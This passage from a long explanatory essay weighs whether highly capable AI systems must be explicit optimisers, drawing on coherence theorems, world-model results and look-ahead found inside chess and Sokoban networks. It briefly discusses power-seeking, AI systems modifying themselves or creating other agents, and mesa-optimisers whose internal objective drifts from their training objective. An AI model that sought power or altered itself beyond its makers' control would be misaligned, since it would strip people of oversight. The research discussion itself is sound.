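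Branwen's claim about learning raises another doubt, because the training rules exclude reinforcement learning that rewards effects on the world, so the predictor could not improve by trying things and seeing what works. The 2025 paper answers that probabilities are enough to design good experiments. If two theories are equally likely, an experiment for which they predict opposite results yields one bit of information, and one on which they agree yields none. People could run the useful experiment and add the result to the data for a later version. This is a good answer for science, where experiments are often slow anyway, but it is less convincing for programming, where an agent can learn from a huge number of its own attempts.

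The design is also unfinished. The 2026 paper lists requirements for the program that rewrites the text but gives no complete algorithm, and its safety argument does not establish that the predictor would be accurate enough to compete. The guardrail has the best commercial prospects because it doesn't have to replace agents. Developers would only have to run the checks and give up the actions the guardrail blocks.

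### What developers had built by late 2026

In 2025 Bengio and colleagues described the leading AI companies as increasingly focused on general agents. *Aren’t AIs just tools?*, a page on the website of Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives the reason as business sense and demand from users. Both sources are critical of the trend and neither measures demand, but the record of what AI systems have done points the same way. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, a report written mostly by Google DeepMind researchers, list several large projects by AI systems, partly from developers' own accounts:

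- converting Bun, a program of 500,000 lines, from one programming language to another in under two weeks;
- finding and confirming nearly a thousand security flaws in the Linux kernel, and drafting patches for them;
- producing hundreds of mathematical manuscripts in a single batch, many of them in a form that a computer can check;
- running tournaments between hypotheses about new uses for existing drugs.

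These projects show that developers find long, largely automated work worth attempting, though the projects also have fairly clear end points. Somebody who wants a program converted wants the work to continue when a test fails and to stop once the new version works. Branwen would expect this demand for persistence within a task, and Drexler would expect the task to be bounded. The drug tournaments also fit Drexler's picture because the process that compares candidates connects several AI agents and need not occur inside any one model.

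Impressive projects are weak evidence about ordinary use, partly because they are expensive. Genewein and colleagues say today's most demanding tasks are possible only at high cost. But they estimate that the computing cost of a fixed AI workload will fall at least fourfold a year, so a job that costs $1 billion now would cost about $250,000 in six years. If that is right, price will soon stop limiting demand for such work. They also expect tasks that still need people to become bottlenecks, which would increase the pressure to automate them, much as Branwen argues.

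Much of what companies sell as "agentic AI" is more modest. *Validity Is What You Need* (2025) observes that the term often refers to a program that coordinates several calls to a language model, or several separate AI systems. It suggests a "realist" definition of agentic AI as a way to deliver multi-step AI tools to a business. This is close to Drexler's services, although sellers market the products as replacements or assistants for employees.

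Demand for optimisers is hard to measure by counting agents. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) notes that "agent" has no widely accepted definition, and grades systems on five features: interaction with an environment, learning, autonomy, goal-directed behaviour and coherence over time. A company's survey might count both a program that reads an invoice, extracts the total and files it in three fixed steps, and a system that works on a large program for two weeks and decides for itself what to try when a test fails. Only the second is much evidence that people want behavioural optimisers. To distinguish them, a survey would have to record how long the system runs without approval, whether it chooses its own next step, and what it does when a step fails.

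## What the theorems about rational and general agents show

Strong demand for optimisers would explain why developers build them, but it would not mean that advanced capability requires one. A mathematical proof that any sufficiently competent system must be an optimiser would establish that requirement. The closest results concern consistent preferences and models of the world. There is also an unfinished attempt to prove that systems that behave like agents have the internal structure of an agent.

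### Money pumps and expected utility

Suppose an agent prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and will pay one unit of money to swap what it has for something it prefers. It starts with C. It pays one unit to swap C for B, another to swap B for A, and a third to swap A for C. It now has C again but three fewer units of money, and the cycle can repeat until its money runs out. Philosophers call this a money pump.

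The money pump is an argument against circular preferences. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, from the 1940s, rules out circular preferences by assumption and assumes a good deal more. It concerns lotteries, meaning options whose possible outcomes have known probabilities, and it has four conditions:

- Given any two lotteries, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them (completeness).
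- If it likes L at least as much as M, and M at least as much as N, it likes L at least as much as N (transitivity).
- If it prefers L to M and M to N, it is indifferent between M and some mixture of L and N (continuity).
- Mixing L and M with the same share of a third lottery never changes which of them it prefers (independence).

If an agent's preferences meet all four conditions, there is a utility function U such that the agent prefers L to M exactly when L has the higher expected utility. The function is unique except for its zero point and its unit, which are arbitrary, as they are on a temperature scale.

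We can work out the agent's utilities from its choices. For example, we can set the utility of a gold medal at 1 and that of a bronze medal at 0. If the agent is indifferent between a certain silver and a lottery with a 70% chance of gold and a 30% chance of bronze, silver has a utility of 0.7. The agent will therefore prefer a certain silver to an even chance of gold or bronze, which has an expected utility of 0.5.

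The agent doesn't have to calculate any of this. The numbers summarise preferences that it already has, and it could store those preferences as a list. So the theorem says nothing about explicit optimisers. It also gives no reason to think that a capable system will meet the conditions, which is what coherence arguments try to supply. AI Impacts sets out the reasoning in three steps:

1. An agent that violates the conditions will, in at least some situations, make choices that are strictly worse by its own standards.
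2. Advanced AI will tend to avoid options that are predictably worse by its own standards, because its makers, its own efforts or competition will have optimised it for making good choices.
3. So advanced AI will roughly maximise expected utility.

The situations in step 1 may never arise. An agent with circular preferences loses nothing if nobody offers it the whole cycle of trades. An agent can also avoid a trap without repairing its preferences. Suppose it can't rank a week in Paris against a week in Rome, and an extra €10 doesn't help it decide. A trader could get it to swap "Paris plus €10" for Rome, and then Rome for Paris, leaving it €10 poorer. But if the agent follows the rule "never accept something worse than what you could have kept", it will refuse the second swap and lose nothing, even though it still violates completeness. The philosopher Adam Bales argued in 2023 that avoiding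 exploitation does not imply maximising expected utility.

### A utility function for any behaviour

Shah, in *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior*, objects that the conclusion is empty even if the argument works. The theorem doesn't specify what counts as an outcome, so an outcome could be a whole history of everything that happens. Take any policy π that picks one action at each point, and give each history h the utility

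U(h) = 1 if every action in h is the one that π picks at that point, and 0 otherwise.

An agent that follows π is certain to get 1, the highest utility available. A robot that only twitches is therefore a perfect utility maximiser if the histories in which it keeps twitching have a utility of 1. So is the victim of the money pump, if the histories in which it keeps paying have a utility of 1. We therefore can't predict anything about what a system will do just from knowing that it maximises some utility function over histories.

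Ngo broadly agreed with Shah in 2019. If outcomes included only what the agent owns at the end, the money pump would be a real failure again. But a tourist who pays to travel in a circle and enjoys the trip would then also count as irrational. To be useful, the argument must specify which outcomes a system could plausibly care about, and the theorem doesn't specify them.

Yudkowsky's test counts a system as an optimiser only if calling it one shortens the description of what happens. The twitching robot fails this test because the function U contains a complete copy of the policy, so it explains nothing that the policy doesn't. But the test is not part of the theorem, and a capable system might also fail it.

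### Whether optimisation removes incoherence

Defenders of coherence arguments claim that we should not expect to be able to name in advance a violation of coherence that a highly optimised agent will commit. *Sufficiently optimized agents appear coherent*, from Arbital, a website on mathematics and AI alignment to which Yudkowsky was a main contributor, argues that strong and general optimisation should remove any violation that is easy to detect. If people can see in advance that an AI will waste money in a particular way, the AI or its makers can see it too. In Arbital's example, an AI that keeps paying for circular taxi rides may notice the waste and change itself, or its programmers may change it.

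This is weaker than the claim that such an agent is coherent, since it might have many flaws that people cannot find. It also applies only to agents that have been optimised enough. *Relevant powerful agents will be highly optimized* (Yudkowsky and alexei, 2015) gives two reasons to think that any agent powerful enough to threaten humanity's existence will meet this condition. The practical ways to produce such an agent tend to involve strong, general optimisation, and an agent that was not already highly optimised would probably optimise itself. Yudkowsky put the probability at 75%.

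They also say the claim could be false if developers put a great deal of computing power into known algorithms and then somehow prevented the resulting system from modifying itself or creating other agents. Scaling up neural networks resembles the first half of this scenario. But gradient descent is also a strong optimisation process, so it is unclear whether a large trained network would be an exception to the claim or an example of it. That depends on whether training reduces incoherence in general or only the mistakes that lower the network's training score.

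AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* accepts Shah's point about what is logically possible but argues that incoherent systems face pressure to change. An agent has an incentive to reform preferences that leave it worse off, and the people or processes that produce agents have an incentive to make them more coherent. Coherent agents may also have an advantage over others.

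Nobody has shown how strong the pressure towards coherence is. An agent that loses two cents a year to inconsistent preferences has little reason to change them, particularly if changing takes effort or makes it worse at something else. *Contra “Strong Coherence”* points out that neither humans nor other animals are strongly coherent, and predicts the same of deep learning systems. The human case is fairly strong evidence that expert ability doesn't require a utility maximiser, but it leaves open whether abilities far beyond those of humans would. Hägele and colleagues measured a different kind of inconsistency, since a model's answers can vary without its preferences being circular.

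Theorems about power-seeking can't fill this gap, because they generally assume an agent that maximises a reward or utility function and then derive how it would behave, for example whether it would keep its options open. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, points out that power could help with many goals even if few agents pursue it. Money would help Thorstad with many goals, but he would not rob a bank to get it. Arguments from the first claim to the second often assume that artificial agents optimise their goals, which Thorstad, citing Bales, says may not be obvious. Arguments that assume this can't be evidence that capable agents are optimisers.

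### What an agent must know to adapt

Other theorems start from an agent's measurable performance and don't assume that its preferences are consistent. In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) ask what an agent must have learned if it makes good decisions even after its environment changes. They consider changes that fix or shift one variable regardless of the other variables' values, and random mixtures of such changes. In the version of the result about agents, the agent knows which change has occurred.

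Suppose an agent decides each morning whether to carry an umbrella. Carrying it costs 1 and getting wet costs 4, so it should carry the umbrella when the chance of rain is above 1/4. Now tell the agent that a machine will force rain with probability q, and otherwise the weather will take its usual course. If the agent chooses perfectly and switches to carrying the umbrella at q = 1/16, the total chance of rain at that point must be 1/4. The usual chance of rain, r, therefore satisfies

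1/16 + (15/16) × r = 1/4,

which gives r = 0.2. The agent's decisions reveal the probability, although nobody has looked inside it.

Similar questions reveal what causes what. If somebody pushes a barometer's needle to "rain", the weather stays the same, so an agent that still decides well must in effect know that the weather moves the needle and not the reverse. Richens and Everitt prove that, for almost all tasks of this kind, the causal model of everything that affects the agent's score can be recovered from its optimal decisions under every mixture of changes. If the decisions are slightly worse than optimal, the error in the recovered model grows roughly in proportion to the shortfall.

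The theorem requires that the best decision depend on the environment, and that the decision not change the environment in ways that affect the score. Deciding whether to carry an umbrella qualifies, because the best choice depends on the rain but doesn't affect it. The theorem doesn't cover opening a factory, which does change the environment in such ways, or most of the long tasks that the argument for optimisers relies on.

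### A model hidden in the policy

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, cover tasks in which actions do change the world. They assume that:

- the environment has finitely many states and at least two actions, every state is reachable from every other, and the probabilities of what each action leads to never change;
- the agent observes the full state and its choices involve no randomness;
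- for every goal in a large set, the agent's chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance.

The goals are sequences of up to n subgoals, or choices between such sequences. In one of their examples, a robot must either make a series of repairs to a machine or find an engineer and report the fault.

Let P be the probability that a certain action in one state leads to another particular state. The theorem says that the agent's policy alone is enough to calculate an estimate P̂ with an error of at most

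|P̂ − P| ≤ √[2P(1 − P) ÷ ((n − 1)(1 − δ))].

If P = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, the error is at most about 0.075 for an agent that can handle 101 subgoals, and at most about 0.0075 for one that can handle 10,001. If P is 0.01, the limit for 101 subgoals is about 0.015, which is larger than P, so such an agent may know very little about rare events.

The proof treats the agent's choices as bets. Suppose pulling a lever starts a machine with probability P. The agent has to pull the lever ten times, and with its first action it bets that the machine will start either at most r times or more than r times. An optimal agent bets on whichever is more likely. If it bets on "more than r" for every r up to 6, and on "at most r" from 7 upwards, P must lie between about 0.65 and 0.74. With 100 pulls, if the agent changes its bet at r = 70, P must lie between about 0.694 and 0.704. Repeating this for every action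 and every pair of states gives a complete model of the environment.

The result does not hold for agents that care only about the next step. Richens and colleagues construct an agent that always makes the best choice for immediate goals, and whose policy would be the same whatever the probabilities were. To start a machine at the next step, for example, the agent needs to know which action is most likely to start it, but not how likely that is.

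They also tested the method on agents in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. All the agents failed completely at some goals, which broke the third assumption, but the recovered model was still accurate on average. It became more accurate as the agents learned to handle longer goals.

The theorem's assumptions about the environment are quite restrictive. It assumes that every state can be reached from every other, so no mistake is permanent, whereas a real factory can burn down. It also assumes that the probabilities never change, which rules out a supplier who becomes less reliable over the year. The theorem is good evidence that broad competence requires knowledge of how the world works, but the exact bound doesn't apply to real-world systems.

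### Relaxing the conditions

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that act partly at random and can't see everything. For such agents, the theorem holds only if δ is below one half, because an agent that chose between the two bets by tossing a coin would do at least half as well as the best agent, but nothing about P could be learned from its choices. The paper also shows that, for agents without randomness, goals that offer a choice between two sequences are enough to recover the model.

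*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) requires the agent to do well only on average. If one bet wins with probability 0.9 and the other with probability 0.1, an agent that picks the wrong one 10% of the time wins 82% of its bets. That is about 9% worse than the best agent, so an agent that does better than this must tell the bets apart more reliably. But if the probabilities are 0.51 and 0.49, an agent that always picks the wrong bet wins only about 4% less often than the best agent. To perform well, an agent therefore has to learn the differences that matter to its score, but it can ignore those that hardly matter. Nayebi proves a similar result about memory. When an agent can't see the full state, it has to remember enough of the past to tell apart situations that call for different bets.

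Nayebi concludes that tasks select only for the structure they test. *World Models in Pieces* (2026) argues that general agents are typically near-optimal only at certain critical steps, and proves that in this case, not every probability in the environment can be determined from the policy alone. For example, a delivery robot might have an exact model of which bridge gets blocked but only a rough model of the side streets.

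### Why a model does not imply a search

Richens and colleagues state that their theorem proves that the policy contains a world model, but not that the agent uses it to plan. The information could be present in a form that no part of the agent uses as a model.

The Kingston table of shortest routes is an example. If the stored route between two intersections is a single stretch of road, the two must be neighbours. Someone who checked every pair could redraw nearly the whole road map, missing only roads that aren't the shortest way between their own ends. In that sense the table contains a map, but returning a stored route doesn't involve any search.

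In Cifuentes's proof, the best agent for the test goals moves at random most of the time. With no time limit, random movement will eventually bring it back to the lever as often as necessary, so it never has to plan a route. It only has to choose the right bet at the start. That choice depends on the probabilities, but the agent could have stored the answer for each bet in advance. Cifuentes adds that the result might fail if speed mattered. Real tasks usually have deadlines, and search would probably help most with finding fast routes in unfamiliar places.

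Richens and colleagues conclude that no "model-free" path leads to general agents, meaning that an agent can't become general without learning how its environment behaves. This rules out an extreme version of the case for learned responses, in which a system becomes broadly competent without such knowledge. It doesn't rule out Millidge's version, because learned responses can contain the knowledge implicitly.

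The theorem does suggest that a broadly competent system is close to being an explicit optimiser. Richens and colleagues note that an accurate world model is enough, in principle, to work out a good policy for any well-defined objective. If developers can extract the model, they can attach a planning program to it. Training might also produce a network that plans with its own model, though the theorem doesn't show how likely this is. Richens and colleagues also conclude that training a general agent is at least as hard as learning how its environment works, which may be very hard for much of the real world.

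### Whether behaviour reveals structure

The argument for explicit optimisers requires a theorem that infers internal structure from behaviour. Scott Garrabrant, an alignment researcher, asked in 2019 whether agent-like behaviour implies agent-like architecture. According to *Agent structure problem*, the question became better known when Wentworth described a version of it and offered a bounty for progress.

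Alex Altair's *Towards a formalization of the agent structure problem* (2024) sketches what such a theorem might look like. Its term "agent-like behaviour" means roughly what makes a system a behavioural optimiser. "Agent-like structure" means having three parts: a world model, a planning module that proposes actions and predicts their results, and a representation of values that selects among those results. A system with all three would be an explicit optimiser.

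The proposed theorem describes a test that runs each of a large class of policies in every environment of some class and discards those that perform badly. The hope is that the surviving policies have more agent-like structure as the test gets longer and the required performance rises. The environments must be varied, because simple rules can do well in easy ones. If every environment is a maze without loops, for example, a policy can always reach the exit by following the left-hand wall.

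Without a further condition, good behaviour doesn't imply agent-like structure, even when the environments are varied. Any policy that performs well over a finite period has an equivalent lookup table, which lists the policy's action after every possible sequence of observations and contains no planning module.

Altair's remedy is to limit the length of a policy's description. With ten possible observations at each step, a table needs 10²⁰ rows just for the sequences of 20 observations. At one parameter per row, GPT-3 would have room for every sequence of up to 11 observations, but not for all those of 12. The limit excludes such tables but allows shorter programs that behave the same way. This applies the compression argument to all policies, not only those that gradient descent finds.

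The limit can also be too low, because a ten-line program can't do much and a very low limit would exclude every policy that performs well. Altair therefore sets the limit no lower than the length of a policy that is an agent. Another way to exclude tables is to add environments they have no rows for. *When does external behaviour imply internal structure?* opens by illustrating this with the sequence 1, 11, 21, 1211, 111221 and so on, where each term describes the digits of the one before. (The term 21 consists of "one 2, one 1", so the next is 1211.) A program that stores the first nine terms and a program that applies the rule give the same answers for those nine, but only the second can produce the tenth.

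Altair says the idea is not yet even a conjecture, because nobody has defined most of its terms precisely enough to make it true or false. Altair would find it equally exciting to see a proof that some policies perform robustly without any agent-like structure. The rule for the number sequence shows how a policy might do this, since it is short and handles new cases without comparing alternatives or representing a goal. A size limit excludes giant tables, but it doesn't settle whether a compact set of such rules could handle everything that advanced capability involves.

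Even a successful theorem might not apply to large neural networks. It would probably be strongest when the size limit is close to the length of the shortest real agent, leaving little room for anything else. Nobody knows what that length is. If the shortest agent would fit into a small fraction of a modern network, the network also has room for an enormous number of learned responses, and the size limit would do little to exclude them.

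## Evidence from game-playing systems

Board games allow a more direct test than the theorems do. A strong chess or Go program usually combines a neural network that judges positions with a search that tries out future moves. Researchers can switch off the search and measure how well the program still plays. They can also examine the network to see whether it has learned to look ahead.

### How much search adds

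In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned the board game Go by playing against itself, without any human games to copy. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, describe its Monte Carlo tree search, which grows a tree of possible continuations. Each simulation starts from the current position and repeatedly follows the move a with the highest value of

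Q(a) + U(a), where U(a) is proportional to P(a) ÷ (1 + N(a)),

until it reaches a position that isn't in the tree yet. Q(a) is the average value of the positions that earlier simulations reached through the move. P(a) is the probability that the network gave the move at first sight, and N(a) counts how often the search has tried it. The network then evaluates the new position, and the program updates the averages along the path.

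Suppose the constant of proportionality is 1. A move with Q = 0.5, P = 0.6 and 11 visits scores 0.55. A move with Q = 0.45, P = 0.3 and one visit scores 0.60, so the next simulation tries the less explored move. When the search ends, the program favours the moves with the most visits.

Silver and colleagues trained the network to predict which moves its own search would favour and who would win. A better network made the next round of search stronger, which gave the network better moves to learn from. After 40 days of training, they tested the full program, which combined the network with search, against other Go programs. With five seconds of thinking time per move, it achieved an Elo rating of 5,185. The network alone, which played the move to which it gave the highest probability, achieved 3,055.

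On the Elo scale, a player's expected score against an opponent rated D points higher is

1 ÷ (1 + 10^(D/400)),

where a win counts as 1. A player rated 200 points lower can expect to score about 24%. With a gap of 2,130 points, the network alone would win about one game in 211,000 against the full program, though this extrapolates far beyond any games that took place. Even so, the network alone nearly matched AlphaGo Fan, an earlier program with a rating of 3,144 that did search, and that had beaten the European champion in 2015.

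Search also adds a great deal in chess. *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues, 2024) reports a tournament that included AlphaZero and Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine based on AlphaZero. Each engine played in two versions, one using 400 simulations per move and the other using only its move-choosing network. *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026) reports a similar comparison for a program with a much larger search budget.

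| Program | Network alone | With search | Gain | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero (Go), 5 seconds per move | 3,055 | 5,185 | 2,130 | Silver and colleagues |
| AlphaZero (chess), 400 simulations | 1,777 | 2,470 | 693 | Ruoss and colleagues |
| Leela (chess), 400 simulations | 2,292 | 2,858 | 566 | Ruoss and colleagues |
| Self-play chess program of 2026, 100,000 searches | 1,658 | 3,251 | 1,593 | *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* |

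Only the AlphaZero and Leela ratings share a scale, but the gain within each row compares a program with its own network.

The benefit of search also shrank quickly in the 2026 program. The first 10,000 searches per move added 1,456 points, and going to 100,000 added only 137 more. The researchers also trained a much smaller network to imitate the full one. It reached 2,873 with 100,000 searches, which is 241 points below the full network's rating with 10,000. So ten times as much search did not make up for a weaker network, much as in the robot mazes.

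### Strong chess without a tree search

Ruoss and colleagues mainly wanted to know how well a transformer could play chess without searching through later moves. They took 10 million human games and used Stockfish 16, a leading chess engine that does search, to estimate the chance of winning after each legal move in each position. This produced 15.3 billion estimates and would have taken a single processor about 8,864 days. They then trained transformers of up to 270 million parameters to predict these estimates. To choose a move, the program runs the network once for each legal move, usually about 30 times, and plays the move with the highest predicted chance of winning.

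The largest model earned a grandmaster-level rating of 2,895 in fast games against people on the chess website Lichess. It can't have memorised its answers, because nearly every game soon reaches a position nobody has played before. The model also solved 95.4% of the puzzles in one test, though only 1.33% of the test's positions appeared in the training data.

Against other programs on Lichess, however, its rating was only 2,299. Ruoss and colleagues suggest three reasons. People and programs on Lichess mostly play among themselves, so their ratings may not be comparable. Programs may punish the model's occasional tactical mistakes more severely than people do. People also tend to resign in lost positions, whereas programs play on, and the model was surprisingly bad at finishing won games.

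The training data gave every forced win the same value of 100%, whether checkmate was three moves away or ten. In a winning position, the model could therefore start one winning plan, switch to another on the next move, and eventually draw or lose. To prevent this, the program consulted Stockfish whenever the model rated its five best moves above 99%. If Stockfish's evaluation confirmed this, the program played the move Stockfish ranked highest among the five. The grandmaster rating therefore reflects some help from Stockfish, which uses search.

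This is a small example of the problem Soares expects in long tasks, since a series of individually good choices did not reliably lead to the goal. But it doesn't show that finishing a game requires a plan. If the training data had recorded how far away checkmate was, the model could have moved closer to it every turn without remembering any plan.

This program also arguably does some search, because it scores about 30 candidate moves and picks the best. The program as a whole is therefore an explicit optimiser that looks one move ahead. In tests with small models, the version that scored every move solved 83.3% of puzzles, while a version that named a move directly solved 65.7%. The researchers attribute most of this difference to the amount of training data, because each position provides about 30 scores but only one best move.

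Newer networks play chess well in a single pass. According to *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026), BT4, a recent Leela network, won all five games against a person rated above 2,100. *Chessformer* (2026) describes a 191-million-parameter network that learned from Leela to choose moves without search. Adding it to the full Leela engine also improved the engine's play. Versions of Leela with Chessformer networks won several elite computer tournaments in which Stockfish competed.

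*Beyond Search-Imitation* (2026) rates the best searchless networks at up to human master strength and suggests that their usual training limits them. These networks learn from games in which a search chose the moves. When they play without search, they make weaker moves and so reach positions that were rare in those games. The paper proposes letting the network play itself without search and rewarding it for winning. If this works, current ratings understate what learned responses can do.

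The strongest chess engines still search. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) gives computer-match ratings of 3,652 for Stockfish and 3,444 for Leela as of 19 April 2026. The strong searchless networks also learned from programs that search, including the one in *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers* (2025), which learned from Stockfish 17. This fits the case for learned responses, which holds that search may be needed to produce the solutions but not to use them.

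### Look-ahead inside a chess network

A network that plays without an external search might still run one internally. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024), Jenner, Kapur and colleagues looked for such a search in Leela's policy network, which proposes moves. The network is a transformer with 15 layers and 109 million parameters, and it keeps a separate set of activations (internal numbers) for each of the 64 squares.

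"Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network" used puzzles that a learned rule was unlikely to solve. From 900,000 Lichess puzzles, it kept about 22,500 that Leela's network solved and a weaker network did not. In one of them, White moves a knight to g6, Black's only reply is to capture it with a pawn, and White gives checkmate by moving a rook to h4. A network that plans this sequence should represent the rook's move to h4 before it chooses the knight move.

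Jenner and colleagues tested this by changing Leela's activations. They first made a small change to the puzzle, such as removing a piece, that changed Leela's preferred move but hardly affected the weaker network. Then they ran Leela on the original puzzle and replaced the activations for one square, at one layer, with those from the altered puzzle. If this greatly reduced the probability Leela gave the right move, Leela must have been using information stored at that square.

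The destination of the player's second move, h4 in the example, mattered far more than most other squares. Replacing its activations at layer 10 lowered the log-odds of the right move by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. Apart from the destination of the first move and the square that differed in the altered puzzle, replacing the activations of the next most important square lowered the log-odds by only 0.55.

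The researchers also found how some of the information travels. Transformers use components called attention heads to pass information between positions, which in Leela are squares. One head often passed information from the destination of the later move to the destination of the immediate one. Setting that connection, one of about 1.5 million, to zero lowered the log-odds of the right move by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles. Other heads followed the moves of particular pieces, such as knights or rooks. Blocking those that trace the later move's consequences had an effect at least this large in 60% of puzzles.

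Finally, they trained a simple program, called a probe, to read the later move from the activations. It was right 92% of the time, compared with 15% when they trained it on a network with random parameters. A probe shows only that the information is present, but the other experiments show that the network uses it.

This is strong evidence of look-ahead in these puzzles, which Jenner and colleagues selected because they were likely to require it. It is weaker evidence of search, because the researchers did not test whether the network compares several lines of play. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) reports evidence that the network does consider several lines, and that it processes information about positions up to seven moves ahead. How it looks ahead varies greatly with the position. The network had learned from the results of an earlier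 model's tree search, so training directly rewarded it for reproducing what a search would find.

### Right answers that later layers override

Look-ahead does not always determine the network's move. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, worked out which move the same Leela network would choose if its computation stopped after each layer. The rating of its choices rose from 1,082 after layer 10 to 2,268 at the end. But in many puzzles an earlier layer gave the right move and the final output was wrong. The researchers call these "forgotten puzzles" and collected 8,648 difficult ones.

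They repeated Jenner and colleagues' experiments on these puzzles and found that the network still looked ahead. It represented the later moves of the correct solution, and those representations still affected the probability of the right move. The solution involved a sacrifice in 87.3% of the puzzles, but the network usually played a quiet move instead. The later layers increasingly favoured safe positions, which is sensible in ordinary games.

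To test whether this habit caused the mistakes, Sandmann and colleagues adjusted the activations at layer 13 so that the network put less weight on reducing the opponent's threats. This technique, called steering, recovered 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. On a separate set of 10,000 puzzles, the network solved 519 more with the same adjustment but failed 129 that it had previously solved.

The steering results support the explanation but don't fully rule out others. Steering also solved 34.4% of the puzzles in the general set that no layer had solved before, so some of the improvement may come from making the network play more boldly in puzzles where boldness is usually right, rather than from restoring an answer it had already found.

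The mistakes did not come from a badly chosen training objective. When the researchers ran the search that produces Leela's training data on the forgotten puzzles, it gave an average of 93.1% of its visits to the right move. The network has another output that estimates the chance of winning. In 97.0% of the puzzles, this output rated the position after the right move above the position after the move the network chose. Comparing those two positions would usually have corrected the mistake, and the full engine solves forgotten puzzles when it has enough time to search.

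In Leela, learned habits and look-ahead both influence the choice of move, and the habits sometimes override the look-ahead. A network can therefore contain look-ahead without reliably using it, so a wrong answer doesn't show that look-ahead is absent.

### How a Sokoban network plans

Researchers understand planning in more detail in a network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle game in which the player pushes boxes around a grid until every box is on a target. The player can't pull a box, so one bad push can make a level impossible. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) studied this network, which had learned entirely by trial and error, with no search to imitate as Leela's network had. It received 10 points for finishing a level and 1 for moving a box onto a target, and it lost 1 for moving a box off a target and 0.1 for every step.

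The network has three layers, runs through them three times before each action, and keeps its activations from one action to the next. These activations form 96 grids, called channels, with one number per square of the board. The researchers found that 59 of the channels store the plan. For example, a high number on a square in a "box right" channel means that when a box reaches that square, the player will push it right. Some channels cover roughly the next ten steps and others cover later ones, so the network can plan to push two boxes through the same square in different directions at different times.

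When the researchers erased what these 59 channels had carried over from the previous step, the share of levels solved fell by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% when they did the same to the other 37 channels. They also edited the plan by changing the numbers in the box-movement channels, and the network took the action they wanted in 86.3% of attempts.

The network builds and revises a plan as follows:

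1. It marks short pieces of path next to the boxes and next to the targets.
2. It extends these pieces square by square, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, until they meet. The connections that continue a path in a straight line are stronger than those that turn it, so a path usually turns only when it can't go straight on.
3. Walls and other obstacles produce negative numbers, which stop a path from passing through them.
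4. If a path reaches a dead end, the negative numbers spread back along it and erase it, so that another path can grow.
5. If two paths would push the same box in different directions, each weakens the other until only the stronger remains.

In one level, a path growing backwards from a target went straight on at a junction, met a wall, turned, and met another wall. Negative numbers then spread back towards the junction, and the path grew along the other branch until it met the path from the box. When the researchers made the negative numbers near the second wall positive, the network kept the bad path and planned to push the box through the wall.

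Extra thinking time gives the paths more chances to grow and recover from dead ends. Taufeeque and colleagues cite an earlier finding that showing the network the first position ten times before it moved raised its success rate by 4.7%. They also cite evidence that the network often pauses for a few steps before acting, and that its plan changes faster during these pauses. The network had learned when to use more computation, although the pauses lowered its score.

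### Whether the Sokoban network is an explicit optimiser

Taufeeque and colleagues say that the network is a mesa-optimiser. A mesa-optimiser must compare candidates using an objective represented inside it. The network clearly has candidates, since several paths can grow at once and compete. It does not construct and score complete plans one by one, but neither does a map search for a route between two towns.

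It is less clear that the network represents an objective. The strength of a path works somewhat like a score, because targets strengthen paths and obstacles weaken them. But the score does not account for length, even though training penalised every step. The network normally chooses short paths only because they connect sooner. The researchers showed this by planting two unfinished paths in the network's memory, each two squares from the target. The network chose a path of 13 squares over one of 7.

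On balance, the network seems to meet the definition, with an internal objective close to "connect the box to a target". This differs slightly from the training objective, as Hubinger and colleagues warned could happen, though the difference is harmless here. The network doesn't perform general-purpose search, because its goal is built into its connections and nobody can give it a different kind of goal as an input.

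The result also shows that gradient descent can reach a search procedure by small improvements, which had been doubted. The competition between paths formed within the first 1% of training, and four other networks trained from different random starting points developed similar mechanisms. All five networks run the same layers repeatedly, and Vendrov thought the argument for search was stronger for networks of this design.

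Taufeeque and colleagues still can't explain how the network decides when to switch between boxes, or why a small change in an obstacle's shape sometimes changes the plan. *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?* (Du and Chung, 2026) describes a test of automated research. The AI agents rediscovered 75.8% of an earlier study's findings about planning in Sokoban, but not the finding that the network plans from both ends.

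### How games differ from other tasks

Chess and Go have fixed rules that programmers can encode exactly in the search, so a simulated move always has the result it would have in a real game, and only the evaluation of positions can be wrong. A company planning a factory has no exact simulator. It has to predict how suppliers and officials will react, and its errors build up as it looks further ahead. The large rating gains from search in games probably overstate what the same amount of search would add in such cases.

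A computer can also tell who won a game, so AlphaGo Zero could learn from 29 million games against itself without anyone judging its moves, and Stockfish could label billions of chess positions. Few tasks outside games, apart from some in mathematics and programming, allow so many easy and reliable trials. This limits the evidence for both sides, because such trials make it easier both to train learned responses and to search.

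The choice of game may favour look-ahead too. Jenner and colleagues acknowledge that look-ahead might be unusually useful in chess, and players who fail to plan do badly at Sokoban. A network trained on tasks where mistakes do less harm might rely on heuristics instead.

All these systems are also narrow. The Sokoban network trained on 10-by-10 boards, and it failed on zigzag levels larger than 15 by 15 because its plans faded as they grew longer. Strengthening some of its connections let it solve larger levels, but strengthening them too much could leave the plan stuck in a loop. None of the game networks had to learn new rules partway through a game or recognise that an obstacle was of a new kind. Advanced capability includes tasks that can require both.

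## Evidence from language models

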